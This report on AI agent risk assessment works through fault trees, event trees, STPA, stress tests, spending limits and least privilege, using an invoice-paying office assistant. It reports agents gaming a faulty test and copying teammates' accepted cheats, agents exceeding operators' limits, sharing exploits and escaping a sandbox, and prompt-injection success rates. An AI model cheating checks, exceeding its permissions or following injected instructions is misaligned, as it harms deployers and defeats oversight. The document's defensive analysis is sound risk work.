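| Anthropic, version 2.2 | CBRN weapons; cyber operations (under assessment) | Autonomous AI research and development | AI Safety Levels 1 to 3, with higher levels not yet defined |
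| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation | Machine-learning research; misalignment | Critical capability levels, with alert thresholds for early warning |
| Meta, version 1.1 | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological | None listed | Moderate: release with safeguards. High: no release. Critical: stop development |

The division is approximate. A cybersecurity threshold mostly covers people using a model to attack others, but an agent can also break into systems without being asked to, as OpenAI's agents did in the summer of 2026. The thresholds on AI research belong with autonomy because a system that can do much of a developer's research could speed up the development of more dangerous models. Google DeepMind's misalignment threshold comes closest to addressing the risk that an agent will work against the people in charge of it.

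None of these thresholds would apply to an office assistant that pays the wrong supplier. The frameworks deal with severe harm, but most damage from agents will probably be far more ordinary. Deployers therefore have to decide how much ordinary loss to tolerate, usually without a regulator's figure to start from.

Some developers also judge a new model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. This is reasonable because withholding a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is freely available. But each release raises the baseline for the next, so ten releases that each add 5% would raise the total risk by 63% without any one of them looking alarming. The NRC's 0.1% is also relative to existing risks, but its baseline excludes nuclear plants, so building one plant doesn't increase the risk allowed for the next. Developers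 could compare each release with the risk at a fixed date as well as with the current market.

Bengio and colleagues find that, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, the frameworks typically don't use explicit quantitative risk thresholds. A few do contain numbers. At the end of 2025, xAI based its thresholds on scores on public tests of dangerous capabilities, and Magic, a smaller developer, also used capability test scores. These scores measure ability, and nobody can infer from a 50% score on a hacking test whether to expect a serious attack every year or every century.

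An airliner's manufacturer also has to convince the FAA that the aircraft's risks are acceptable, whereas there is still no established outside check on an AI developer's decision to accept a risk. A numerical risk limit would not fix this by itself, but it would give an outside reviewer something definite to check.

### From a tolerable total to a rate per session

Suppose people start 100 million agent sessions a day worldwide, and society decides to tolerate one catastrophe a year. That is 36.5 billion sessions a year, so the tolerable rate is one catastrophe per 36.5 billion sessions, or about 2.7 per 100 billion.

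The tolerable risk per session depends on several choices, including whether to fix the total number of failures or the rate. If the total is fixed and use doubles, each session has to become twice as safe. Aviation instead limits the rate of failures per flight hour, so twice as much traffic would allow twice as many failures. Use of agents is growing quickly enough for this choice to matter within a year or two.

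Concorde's regulators would also have divided the allowance among the different ways a catastrophe could happen. If there were 100 ways, each would be allowed about 2.7 catastrophes per 10 trillion sessions. No developer could demonstrate a rate that low by testing. Demonstrating even the undivided rate with 95% confidence would take about 110 billion sessions without a catastrophe, which is three years of worldwide use.

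An average limit over all sessions is misleading because most agents don't have access to anything important enough to cause a catastrophe. If only 1% of sessions have such access, the tolerable rate of catastrophe for those sessions is about 2.7 in a billion, a hundred times higher than the average, and the rest need no catastrophe limit. Restricting what agents can access may therefore be a more realistic way to meet the target than making every agent a hundred times more reliable.

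The arithmetic also does not account for how failures cluster. Copies of one model share their flaws, so a year might pass with no catastrophes and then a single bad update might cause several in an afternoon. The long-run average could be the same as if the catastrophes were spread evenly over time. In 1980, the NRC's advisers addressed a similar problem by proposing to count a large number of early deaths in one accident somewhat more heavily than the same number spread over many accidents. An AI regulator might reasonably do the same, or set a separate limit on the largest loss that one fault could cause.

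### The dispute over numbers

A main argument for numerical thresholds is that verbal ratings are too vague. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* argues that a threshold should be specific enough for several evaluators with the same resources to judge a model the same way. A "high" rating that leads to safeguards at one company and a ban on release at another falls far short of that standard. With a common numerical measure of risk, a buyer could compare two agents, or an agent with the clerk it would replace, and an auditor could tell whether a developer had missed its target.

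Numbers also make it easier for the public to take part in setting a tolerable level of risk. A legislature can debate whether to tolerate one catastrophe a year or one a century much more easily than whether a model gives "meaningful" help to a novice, which depends on expert judgement about laboratory skills. The NRC's advisers described choosing safety criteria as mainly a social and political task.

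An obvious objection to a numerical limit for AI is that nobody has the data. British regulators could start from a known rate of accidents per flight hour, but no such record exists for AI catastrophes. An estimate would have to multiply several guesses together, and the result could look much more precise than any of them. A developer that has calculated a risk of one in a million may then stop looking for problems. If exceeding the limit would block a release, the developer also has an incentive to choose favourable assumptions. In banking, the 99.9% figure reassured people for years although the actual protection was much weaker than it implied.

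Nuclear engineers had almost the same argument. Severe reactor accidents were too rare to give a reliable frequency, and in 1987 the NRC's advisers acknowledged a "fundamental inability to accurately predict and calculate precise values of risk". They blamed variable data, imperfect understanding of the physics and analyses that would inevitably leave something out. They still thought the NRC and the industry would make more balanced and consistent decisions with the safety goals than without them. The commissioners accepted the goals as a guide to whether the regulations were good enough, but did not apply them to individual licensing decisions.

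The employer can still use a rough estimate to rank its options. It may not know whether forged invoices will fool the assistant once a year or fifty times. But if human approval of every new payee would stop nine in ten of those forgeries, it is more effective than a control that would stop two in ten, however many there are. Expert estimates can support the same kind of comparison for larger risks if the experts state a range and apply the same assumptions to each option.

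Ranking can identify the safest of three agents without showing that any of them is safe enough. To show that, someone has to compare the range of estimates with the limit, and a wide range will often include the limit. Suppose experts put the annual chance of a disaster somewhere between one in a million and one in a hundred, with each tenfold step in that range equally likely, and the limit is one in a thousand. The middle estimate is one in 10,000, which is within the limit. The mean is about one in 920, just over the limit, because the high end of the range accounts for most of the mean. The NRC chose to use means and also asked for an account of the main uncertainties. If an AI regulator set a limit without saying which estimate to compare with it, developers could choose the one that made their agents look safest.

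*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that risk thresholds can help to set capability thresholds. For example, a public authority could decide how much additional risk of a major biological attack it will tolerate, then ask experts how capable a model would have to be to exceed that limit under various safeguards. Developers would then test for that level of capability, which they can do reasonably well, and nobody would have to calculate a new probability of catastrophe for each release. The capability threshold would still rest on uncertain estimates, but outsiders could see and dispute them.

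Different harms also call for different limits. For harms that could be widespread and hard to reverse, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, recommend setting capability thresholds in advance and keeping the means to take over from a system or shut it down. For harms that happen often and spread quickly, they prioritize prompt response and containment. Numerical limits are easiest to defend for frequent harms, because these produce data. For example, the employer can set a maximum error rate for the office assistant and, with 20,000 payments a year, find out within months whether the assistant exceeds it.

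## Finding hazards and estimating how likely they are

An employer that has set a maximum annual loss for its AI office assistant still has to work out whether losses are likely to exceed it. To do that, it needs a list of what could go wrong and an estimate of how often each problem will happen. Engineers and bank supervisors have had methods for both for decades. Their methods for finding hazards suit agents fairly well. Analysts can also use the methods for estimating likelihood, but many of the inputs for agents are guesses.

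### What can go wrong

The most ordinary hazard is a misread task. If a manager tells the assistant to "clear the backlog", it may pay every invoice in the queue, including those a colleague had put on hold. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) distinguish between harm caused by a system failing at what people want and harm caused by a system succeeding at something they don't want. They expect harmful successes to be harder to predict and to do more damage, partly because ordinary accuracy tests check for failures.

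Tool errors arise when the agent uses other software. For example, if the bank's system is slow to respond to a payment, the assistant may treat the delay as a failure and submit the payment again, paying the supplier twice.

Prompt injection involves an adversary, so its frequency depends on what an attacker expects to gain as well as on how the agent works.

An agent may also pursue goals beyond its task, or use means that nobody approved. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) examines 22 reports of agents that acted, or tried to act, outside their operators' limits. In thirteen of these incidents the agent carried on instead of stopping, and in six it could not have completed the task within the limits. Developers' figures imply that unauthorised coordination between agents was about 47 times as common on tasks they never solved as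 on tasks they did solve. Analysts should therefore pay special attention to impossible tasks, such as matching an invoice to an order that doesn't exist.

### Failures that spread between agents

Agents working in teams can pick up cheating from one another, a hazard that tests of a single agent can't reveal. Vaid (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, where reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. The 17 experiments covered six commercial models and 20,111 agent sessions, most of them with OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

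Every agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. Its instructions were not to tailor code to a particular test, and to abort and explain if it couldn't do the task. An agent counted as cheating if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 with a shared record of teammates' code from the previous round, labelled as accepted or rejected. In the first round the record was empty, yet 33% of agents cheated. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of the lone agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and instructions without the sentence.

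Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats helped only partly. In one experiment an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the conversation cheated, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. This difference nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

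Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Over three further rounds, the share of agents cheating on one problem rose from 11% to 30%. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the rest cheated 2% of the time. On another problem the cheating did not spread, so the effect depends heavily on the task.

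An accepted cheat gives other agents both apparent permission and working code to imitate. When agents were told in a single line that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, so permission clearly matters. But most agents still copied, which suggests that the working code matters too. Models also differ. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But in work by Hu and colleagues, cited by Vaid, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so it isn't safe to assume that any one model is immune.

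All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the percentages don't show how often an outbreak starts in ordinary use. In at least one real case, OpenAI's agents shared exploits on an improvised message board during the incident in which they breached Hugging Face. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* concludes that bad behaviour seems to have spread through the group, but that it is unclear how strong the effect was. The agents would probably have found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat.

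Analysts should list every shared record, memory or chat as a route by which one agent's failure can reach the others.

### Threat modelling

Threat modelling usually starts from an attacker. The analyst lists what is worth stealing or damaging, who might want to do so, where they could get in, and what steps they would have to take, then looks for a step that a control could block. For the office assistant, the targets include the bank account and the payroll file. A fraudster could get in through an email, an attachment, a calendar invitation or a supplier's website.

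Security engineers have checklists for finding hazards. STRIDE, for example, lists six kinds of threat: false identity, tampering, deniable actions, leaks, loss of service and unauthorised privileges. MITRE ATT&CK catalogues the techniques that real attackers use. But *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that these tools assume human attackers whose methods are fairly stable. The tools work well for prompt injection, but they need adapting for an agent that causes harm without an attacker.

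### Fault trees and event trees

Nuclear engineers used probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the frequency of accidents too rare to count. The method breaks a disaster into smaller failures, estimates the probability of each, and combines the results. According to Jackson and colleagues, the Reactor Safety Study, which the NRC published in 1975, was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees for this purpose.

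A fault tree works backwards from an unwanted event to its causes. For example, a fraudster gets paid only if the assistant requests the payment and the payment check misses it. The assistant might request it because it misjudged a forged invoice or because it followed hidden instructions. The analyst joins causes with an AND gate where all of them must occur, and with an OR gate where any one is enough.

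Suppose that each month there is a 10% chance of a misjudged forgery, a 5% chance of a successful injection, and a 10% chance that the check misses a bad request. If the two causes are independent, the chance of at least one bad request is 0.10 + 0.05 − (0.10 × 0.05), or 14.5%. Multiplying this by the 10% chance that the check fails gives about a 1.5% chance of a loss each month. Every route to the loss passes through the check, so halving its failure rate halves the chance of a loss, while halving the chance of an injection reduces it by only about a sixth. This estimate is too low if the same trick fools both the assistant and the check, which is an example of common-cause failure.

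An event tree works forwards from an initial failure, such as a broken cooling pipe in a reactor. It branches on whether the reactor shuts down, whether the emergency cooling starts and whether the containment building holds. Each path ends in a safe shutdown, a damaged core or a release of radioactive material. The frequency of a path is the frequency of the initial failure multiplied by the probability of each branch along the way. Engineers often use fault trees to estimate these probabilities.

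The 1975 study proved more useful for identifying the main sources of risk than for estimating the total risk. A review group told the NRC in 1978 that the study greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates, and the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary in January 1979. The accident at Three Mile Island two months later involved a small leak and operator mistakes, which the study had found contributed more to risk than the large pipe breaks regulators had focused on.

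### An event tree for the office assistant

Suppose a large employer's assistant reads 10,000 outside emails a day. The analyst wants to know how often hidden instructions in one of them will lead to a harmful action that nobody catches in time. All the probabilities here are invented:

| Step | Probability | Expected number per day |
|---|---|---|
| An outside email arrives | | 10,000 |
| It carries hidden instructions | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
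| The assistant follows them | 1% | 0.01 |
| The assistant has the permission it needs | 50% | 0.005 |
| Monitoring misses the action | 20% | 0.001 |

The result is 0.001 events a day, or about one every 2.7 years. If the events are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is about 31%.

The employer can also use the branches that end harmlessly to check the estimates. On these figures, monitoring should catch about 1.5 attempts a year. If it catches ten in the first six months, at least one of the estimates is badly wrong, and the employer may learn this before it loses any money.

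Now vary only the success rate, the share of hidden instructions that the assistant follows:

| Success rate | Expected frequency of uncaught harmful actions |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | One in 27 years |
| 1% | One in 2.7 years |
| 10% | Nearly four a year |

An employer might reasonably ignore the risk in the top row but refuse to use the assistant at the risk in the bottom row. Published measurements vary even more. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) tested 13 models in 5,200 trials, using hidden instructions taken from real web pages. The models followed the instructions in up to 8% of trials when they received a page as plain text, but in 0.2% to 1.1% when the format preserved the page's structure. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), a study of industrial document tasks such as procurement and customs classification, 1,953 of 3,000 injections (65%)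 succeeded. Using 65% in the tree gives about 24 events a year, while using 0.2% gives one every 14 years.

Estimates of how many messages carry hidden instructions also vary. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed them on 9,676 pages among 1.2 billion web addresses, or about one in 124,000. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) reports them in about 1% of 196,682 résumés, presumably because applicants have an obvious reason to try. With the other inputs unchanged, the web figure gives one event in 34 years and the résumé figure about 37 a year. Neither study measured email. Many of the web instructions were fairly harmless, and the most common template told AI systems to return random numbers.

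Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the hidden instructions in their collection. If attackers reuse email templates in the same way, successful attacks will probably come in bursts, because a given template may work on the assistant either every time or never.

### Looking for accidents in which nothing breaks

Fault trees are less helpful when every component works. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method associated with the engineer Nancy Leveson, treats safety as a problem of control. It has four steps:

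1. Name the losses to avoid and the hazardous states that could lead to them.
2. Map who or what controls the system, the commands they can give, and the information that comes back.
3. Ask how each command could be unsafe because it is missing, wrong for the situation, badly timed, or in force for too long or too short a time.
4. Work out what could cause each unsafe command.

*From Silos to Systems* (2024) explains that the causes to look for in the last step include missing feedback and a controller's inaccurate model of the system.

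Suppose an AI assistant pays invoices in an accounts office. The finance manager can stop it at any time but sees only a summary of its work at five o'clock. One morning someone uploads last month's invoices by mistake, and the assistant spends the day paying them again. The summary is accurate and the manager stops the assistant immediately, but about 80 payments have already gone out. A search for broken parts would find little, whereas System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) leads the analyst to ask how soon the manager can find out what the assistant is doing. An hourly report or an alert about repeated invoice numbers would have reduced the loss.

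STPA doesn't produce a probability. Its results also depend on the analyst's judgement, since two people may draw the same organisation differently and find different hazards.

### Stress tests

Bank supervisors often avoid estimating the probability of a disaster by assuming that it has happened. In a stress test, they specify a bad scenario, such as a deep recession with a collapse in house prices, and calculate each bank's losses and remaining capital. In 2009 US supervisors tested 19 large banking groups this way and told ten of them to raise about $75 billion in total. Banks also run reverse stress tests, in which they assume that the bank has failed and work out what could have caused it.

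The employer could do the same with the assistant. Suppose an attacker gains full control of it for one hour. The account holds £2 million, each payment is capped at £5,000, and the assistant can make a payment every ten seconds. The attacker could make 360 payments in that hour, worth £1.8 million in total. The cap on single payments would protect little of the money, so the employer also needs an hourly or daily limit. The employer can work this out without estimating how often attackers succeed.

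A stress test's weakness is that someone has to choose the scenario. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed the European stress test in July 2011 and needed a government rescue that October. Choosing scenarios for AI agents is harder because there are few past disasters to base them on.

### Attempts to adapt these methods to AI

Wisakanto and colleagues have adapted probabilistic risk assessment to general-purpose AI. They argue that the classic version fits poorly because engineers can't divide a model into parts with known failure rates, and because an AI system can fail in ways that engineers didn't include in their diagrams. Under their framework, assessors examine a system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its access to the outside world, and the areas of life it could affect. For each of these, they imagine the highest plausible level while holding the others constant, then trace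 what harm could follow.

The product is a workbook that generates a risk report card from assessors' estimates. Assessors use reference tables and whatever test evidence they have to place each risk in a broad band of likelihood and severity. Wisakanto and colleagues chose breadth over precision, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question". This is sensible when finding hazards, but two careful teams could still place the same risk in bands a factor of ten apart, and nobody could yet show which was right.

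*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), the main STPA study of loss of control, does not estimate probabilities. It provides prompts that help an analyst find AI-specific causes of lost control, and tries them on an imagined intelligence agency that uses agents to monitor chats. It covers only systems with one controller and one controlled process, and leaves systems with several agents and systems that modify their own training for later work.

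Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to a more realistic case, a coding agent inside a generic AI company. They reconstructed the company's controls from public documents. One unsafe command they identified was a shutdown order that arrives after the harm, because the alert came late or the company took too long to decide. The documents also gave someone authority to expand an agent's deployment but named nobody with authority to shrink it. Human reviewers may also read the agent's explanation of its code first and then look for what it has led them to expect.

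Carlucci and colleagues declined to rank these hazards by likelihood. There have been no catastrophic losses of control from which to calculate a rate, and developers don't publish the operating data needed to estimate one.

Some recent models quantify the risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack by people using AI. Each model combines the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. The team took its baseline figures from threat reports, past cases and expert review. To estimate how much AI changes these figures, the team asked experts what an AI model's scores on two hacking benchmarks would imply. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which describes the general method, relies on expert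 estimates because historical data are scarce.

Nine human experts made estimates for one of the nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business. Language models simulating experts supplied the estimates for the other eight. On the scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The two groups' estimates of total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

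In seven of the nine models, the AI of late 2025 raised the estimated risk. Some of the apparent decreases may be artefacts, because the simulated experts' ranges were narrower than the baseline's. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. The figures are useful mainly because a critic can dispute a particular input.

*From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more ambitious formula. It traces a failure through the layers of a system, multiplies five factors such as frequency and severity, and divides by the effectiveness of the controls. Control effectiveness is the simulated probability of catastrophe without the controls divided by the probability with them. For a warehouse robot, the model gives a control effectiveness of 1.527 and a remaining risk score of 2,563,283. The score doesn't measure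 money or injuries, because it comes from default values that nobody has calibrated to real losses. Karim and colleagues say to use such scores only for comparison, but reporting seven digits makes the score look more precise than it is.

Bouke's model is simpler and better suited to agents that keep trying. At each attempt, the agent may finish the task properly, stop safely, take an action outside its limits, or continue. If the chances stay constant, the probability of an out-of-limits action within *K* attempts is (*e*/*h*) × [1 − (1 − *h*)^*K*], where *e* is the chance of such an action at each attempt and *h* is the combined chance of the first three outcomes, each of which ends the run.

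Suppose the assistant can't finish processing an invoice properly because it matches no order. On each attempt, it has a 1% chance of taking an out-of-limits action, such as creating a false order, and a 4% chance of stopping safely. It otherwise tries again. The chance of an out-of-limits action is 8% within ten attempts and 20% with no limit on attempts. Making the assistant more likely to stop safely therefore reduces the risk, even if the chance of an out-of-limits action on each attempt stays the same.

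Bouke also splits *e* into the chance that the agent tries something outside its limits and the chance that its surroundings let the attempt succeed. This makes it easier to see whether the agent or its permissions need attention. None of the 102 published evaluations that Bouke audited reported all the data needed to estimate the full model.

### Why the inputs are weak

Analysts have few records of agents failing. Pump manufacturers can count how often a pump fails to start, but companies rarely publish how many tasks their agents attempted, how many went wrong and how many near misses a person caught. Incident databases help identify hazards, but analysts can't calculate a failure rate from them without knowing the number of attempts. Jackson and colleagues add that reports tend to be selective and often lack detail about what the AI system contributed.

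The lack of records also makes risk models hard to test. An insurer can test a flood model against past floods, but waiting for an AI catastrophe to test a model would defeat the model's purpose. A shortage of evidence isn't reassuring. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates loss of control as only weakly plausible on current evidence, but attributes this to immature evaluations and doesn't conclude that the risk is low.

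Attackers adapt and look for the least protected part of a system, unlike corrosion in a reactor pipe. If hidden instructions succeed 1% of the time, an attacker who sends 100 independent variations has about a 63% chance that at least one works. The attacker can then reuse the successful version elsewhere, so a success rate measured last month may be far too low. Attackers will also favour assistants with access to money, so the accounts office should expect more attempts than most departments.

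Models change every few months, which can make even good data obsolete. At the rates in the event tree, the assistant would follow hidden instructions about once every 100 days, so the employer would need nearly three years to observe ten cases, which is still a small sample. By then the developer would probably have replaced the model several times. An update may remove an old weakness or introduce a new one. Carlucci and colleagues warn that it can also leave the monitoring tuned to the previous model's behavior. An employer that relies on an event tree should therefore re-estimate the success rate and the chance of detection whenever the model changes, and treat the old figures as a rough starting point.

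## Limiting what an agent can reach and do

In the event tree for the office assistant, a hidden instruction could do harm only if the assistant had permission to carry it out, which was the case 50% of the time. The employer controls this step more directly than any other. If the employer removed enough access to cut that figure to 5%, the expected rate of uncaught harm would fall from one event every 2.7 years to one every 27 years.

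Four of the ten Singapore principles cover controls put in place before an agent starts work: least privilege, traceable identity, auditability and adversarial resilience. Casper and Mindermann find the strongest agreement, both in writing and in industry practice, on design-stage controls such as narrow permissions, agent identities and logs. Methods for testing whether an agent can withstand an attack are less settled.

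### Least privilege

Under least privilege, an agent gets only the access its present task needs. A company usually sets an employee's access when the person joins or changes jobs. An agent's task can change every minute, so Casper and Mindermann want its access to change too, with explicit authorisation for any increase. While the office assistant is matching invoices, it could read the inbox and the order records but not make payments. Once it finds a match, the surrounding software could permit one payment of the invoiced amount to that supplier, then withdraw the permission.

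Software outside the model has to enforce these limits. If the employer writes "never pay more than £5,000" in the assistant's instructions, the model may misread the sentence or an attacker may get the model to ignore it. A payment system that rejects anything over £5,000 enforces the limit whatever the model outputs. The agent's developer can build such checks into each tool and limit how often the agent may use it, but the deployer has to choose the figures. A company that installs an open-source agent on its own machines has to do nearly all of this work itself. Huawei's cloud business warns that an attacker who hijacks OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, can gain full control of the computer if the agent isn't isolated.

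A sandbox provides that isolation by giving an agent a closed environment where it can run programs and change files without reaching the rest of the computer. Casper and Mindermann cite Anthropic's argument that a sandbox must restrict both file and network access, because a hijacked agent can use either one to get around limits on the other. An assistant with an open internet connection could send out any payroll data it can read, while one with unrestricted file access might change the settings that keep it offline. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has network access off by default and can edit only its working folder. The office could have the assistant open attachments in a sandbox that connects only to the ledger and the payment system.

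A sandbox doesn't stop an agent from misusing the access it legitimately has. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists this as the main gap in isolation, which doesn't prevent an agent from following injected instructions. If a sandboxed agent is allowed to pay suppliers, a forged invoice can still lead it to pay a fraudster. Agents can also get out of a sandbox. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment.

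Casper and Mindermann consider least privilege one of the clearest areas of emerging consensus. Public bodies in Singapore, the United States and China recommend it, and China's industry ministry advises against giving agents administrator rights, but the principle is not yet an enforceable regulation. It makes agents somewhat less useful. An agent without web access can't look up a supplier's new address, and whenever an agent is refused access, it must leave the task unfinished or ask a person. In their main report, Casper and Mindermann name the trade-off between capability and security as one of the main challenges in building safer agents. The loss of usefulness is probably small for an agent that processes invoices, which needs the same few tools every day, but it is much larger for a research assistant that may need any site on the web.

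### Spending limits and the market access rule

Stockbrokers faced a similar problem when their software began to send orders faster than anyone could read them. In November 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the market access rule, which appeared in the Federal Register as *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). It applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange or a similar trading system, and makes them check every order before it gets there. A broker's controls must:

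- block orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a credit or capital limit set in advance
- block orders with an implausible price or size, and apparent duplicates
- stay under the broker's direct and exclusive control, so that a customer can't raise its own limit.

The broker's chief executive must certify the controls every year. The SEC's staff explained in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) that if any electronic system helps to execute a trade, the controls must be automated too. The rule sets no dollar figure, so brokers choose their own limits, but they should be able to show why they chose them and how the limits meaningfully restrict possible losses.

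The employer can set limits on the assistant, as a broker does on a customer. In the earlier stress test, an attacker with control of the assistant for an hour could steal £1.8 million in payments of £5,000. Suppose genuine invoices usually come to £60,000 a day, and the employer has its bank enforce a daily cap of £100,000 that only the finance manager can change. The attacker could then take at most £100,000 a day. But if genuine invoices reach £140,000 on the last day of the month, £40,000 of them must wait for the manager. A block on repeated invoice numbers would cause less delay, and it would have stopped the assistant from paying last month's invoices again.

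### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because its software traded for 45 minutes without an effective limit. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to an update of Knight's order router, the program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to the market. A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed an eighth, and nobody checked the work.

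The eighth server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched this function on, so when orders for a new trading programme arrived, the old function started again. It was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted completed trades without retesting the function, so the server kept sending orders. While handling 212 customer orders, the router made about 4 million trades, roughly 1,500 a second.

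Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but no software connected that limit to the router. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion more of some stocks than it had sold, and sold about $3.15 billion more of others than it had bought. At the average rate, the combined imbalance would have passed $2 million in about a second. Senior staff could see the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen didn't show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Engineers then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that had been updated correctly, which activated the old function there too.

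The market access rule had applied to Knight for a year by then. Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that it complied, but in that review it hadn't considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The SEC fined Knight $12 million (*Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine*, Los Angeles Times, 2013). When it announced the fine, the SEC urged brokers to ask of each component what would happen if it failed. *Market Access Rule*, by FINRA, the industry body that supervises US brokers, describes firms that set unreasonable limits, or relied on vendors' controls without understanding how they worked. Employers that leave an agent's spending limits to its supplier could easily make the same mistake.

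Knight's router repeated one error very quickly, with no planning or attacker involved. Numerical limits handle this kind of failure best. They suit trading because most of the possible harm depends on price and quantity. They are less useful against an agent that pays the right amount to the wrong account, and no obvious numerical limit would stop it from emailing one confidential file to a stranger.

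### Identities and short-lived credentials

If the assistant logs in as the finance manager, the bank will record every payment as the manager's. The principle of traceable identity is that each agent has its own verifiable identifier, so others can tell which agent acted, for whom and with what authority. Casper and Mindermann report growing agreement that an agent should act openly on a person's behalf instead of posing as that person.

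The agent also needs credentials, the digital equivalent of keys. These should give access only to what the task requires, expire soon and be impossible for the agent to pass on. When the assistant needs to read an invoice folder, for example, it proves its identity to a login service. The service checks what the employee has authorised and issues a pass that opens only that folder and expires after ten minutes, which limits how long a thief could use a stolen copy. A cloud platform can also tie the pass to the machine where the agent runs, so that a copy doesn't work elsewhere.

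Separate identities also make it possible to divide powers between agents. The office could use one agent to read incoming email and another to make payments, each with its own credentials. An attacker who hijacked the email agent would still have to get a convincing request past the payment agent. The split gives less protection if the payment agent accepts whatever the email agent sends.

Several companies share this work. The model's developer should announce significant changes to the model, because they may be a reason to approve the agent again. The agent's developer builds the system for issuing credentials, the deployer grants and revokes them, and the cloud provider secures the machines. The technology is fairly mature. Google Cloud and Alibaba Cloud already offer identity services for agents, and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its web requests so that sites can distinguish them from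 requests sent by an impostor. Common standards are less advanced, and Casper and Mindermann describe US and Chinese efforts that are still under way. Agents that exist for only a few seconds are especially hard to fit into systems designed for employees.

Short-lived credentials can interrupt long jobs. A ten-minute credential would have to be renewed many times during a three-hour reconciliation of the ledger. Software can do this automatically, but the employer must decide whether renewal should continue after the person who authorised the job has gone home.

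### Logs the agent can't edit

Auditability means an authorised person can reconstruct what an agent did and check that the record is genuine. A useful log for the office assistant would include the email it read, each tool it used, the account number and amount it entered, and the bank's response. Casper and Mindermann also want developers to record the plans an agent rejected and the information that influenced its decisions.

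The assistant shouldn't be able to alter this record. The employer can send each entry to a separate store, under an account the assistant can't use, that accepts additions but no changes. To make tampering visible, the software can attach a short code to each entry, calculated from that entry and the code before it. If someone changes entry 400, the codes from that point on no longer match. An intruder who controls the whole store could recalculate them all, so the employer should regularly copy the latest code outside the store.

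The agent's developer builds the log, and the deployer protects it and decides who looks at it. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them has to keep their records consistent. Regulators broadly agree that automatic records are needed, and the EU's AI Act requires them for systems it classes as high-risk. Logging barely reduces the agent's usefulness, but it takes up storage and reduces privacy somewhat. A full record of an accounts office contains bank details and private messages, which makes the log worth stealing.

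A log prevents harm only if someone or something acts on it in time, and people often don't, as with Knight's 97 emails. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, consider agents' action histories too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. OpenAI has suggested giving users a simpler ledger of actions. With one, an employee in the accounts office could compare twenty payments with twenty invoices in a few minutes, without reading hundreds of tool calls.

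### How well defences against prompt injection work

Adversarial resilience is an agent's ability to withstand, detect and recover from deliberate attack. Model developers should attack their models before release, and agent developers should attack the complete agent and keep doing so as it gains capabilities. Deployers need to test their own tools and suppliers, since nobody else has the same combination. Cloud providers can supply scanning tools.

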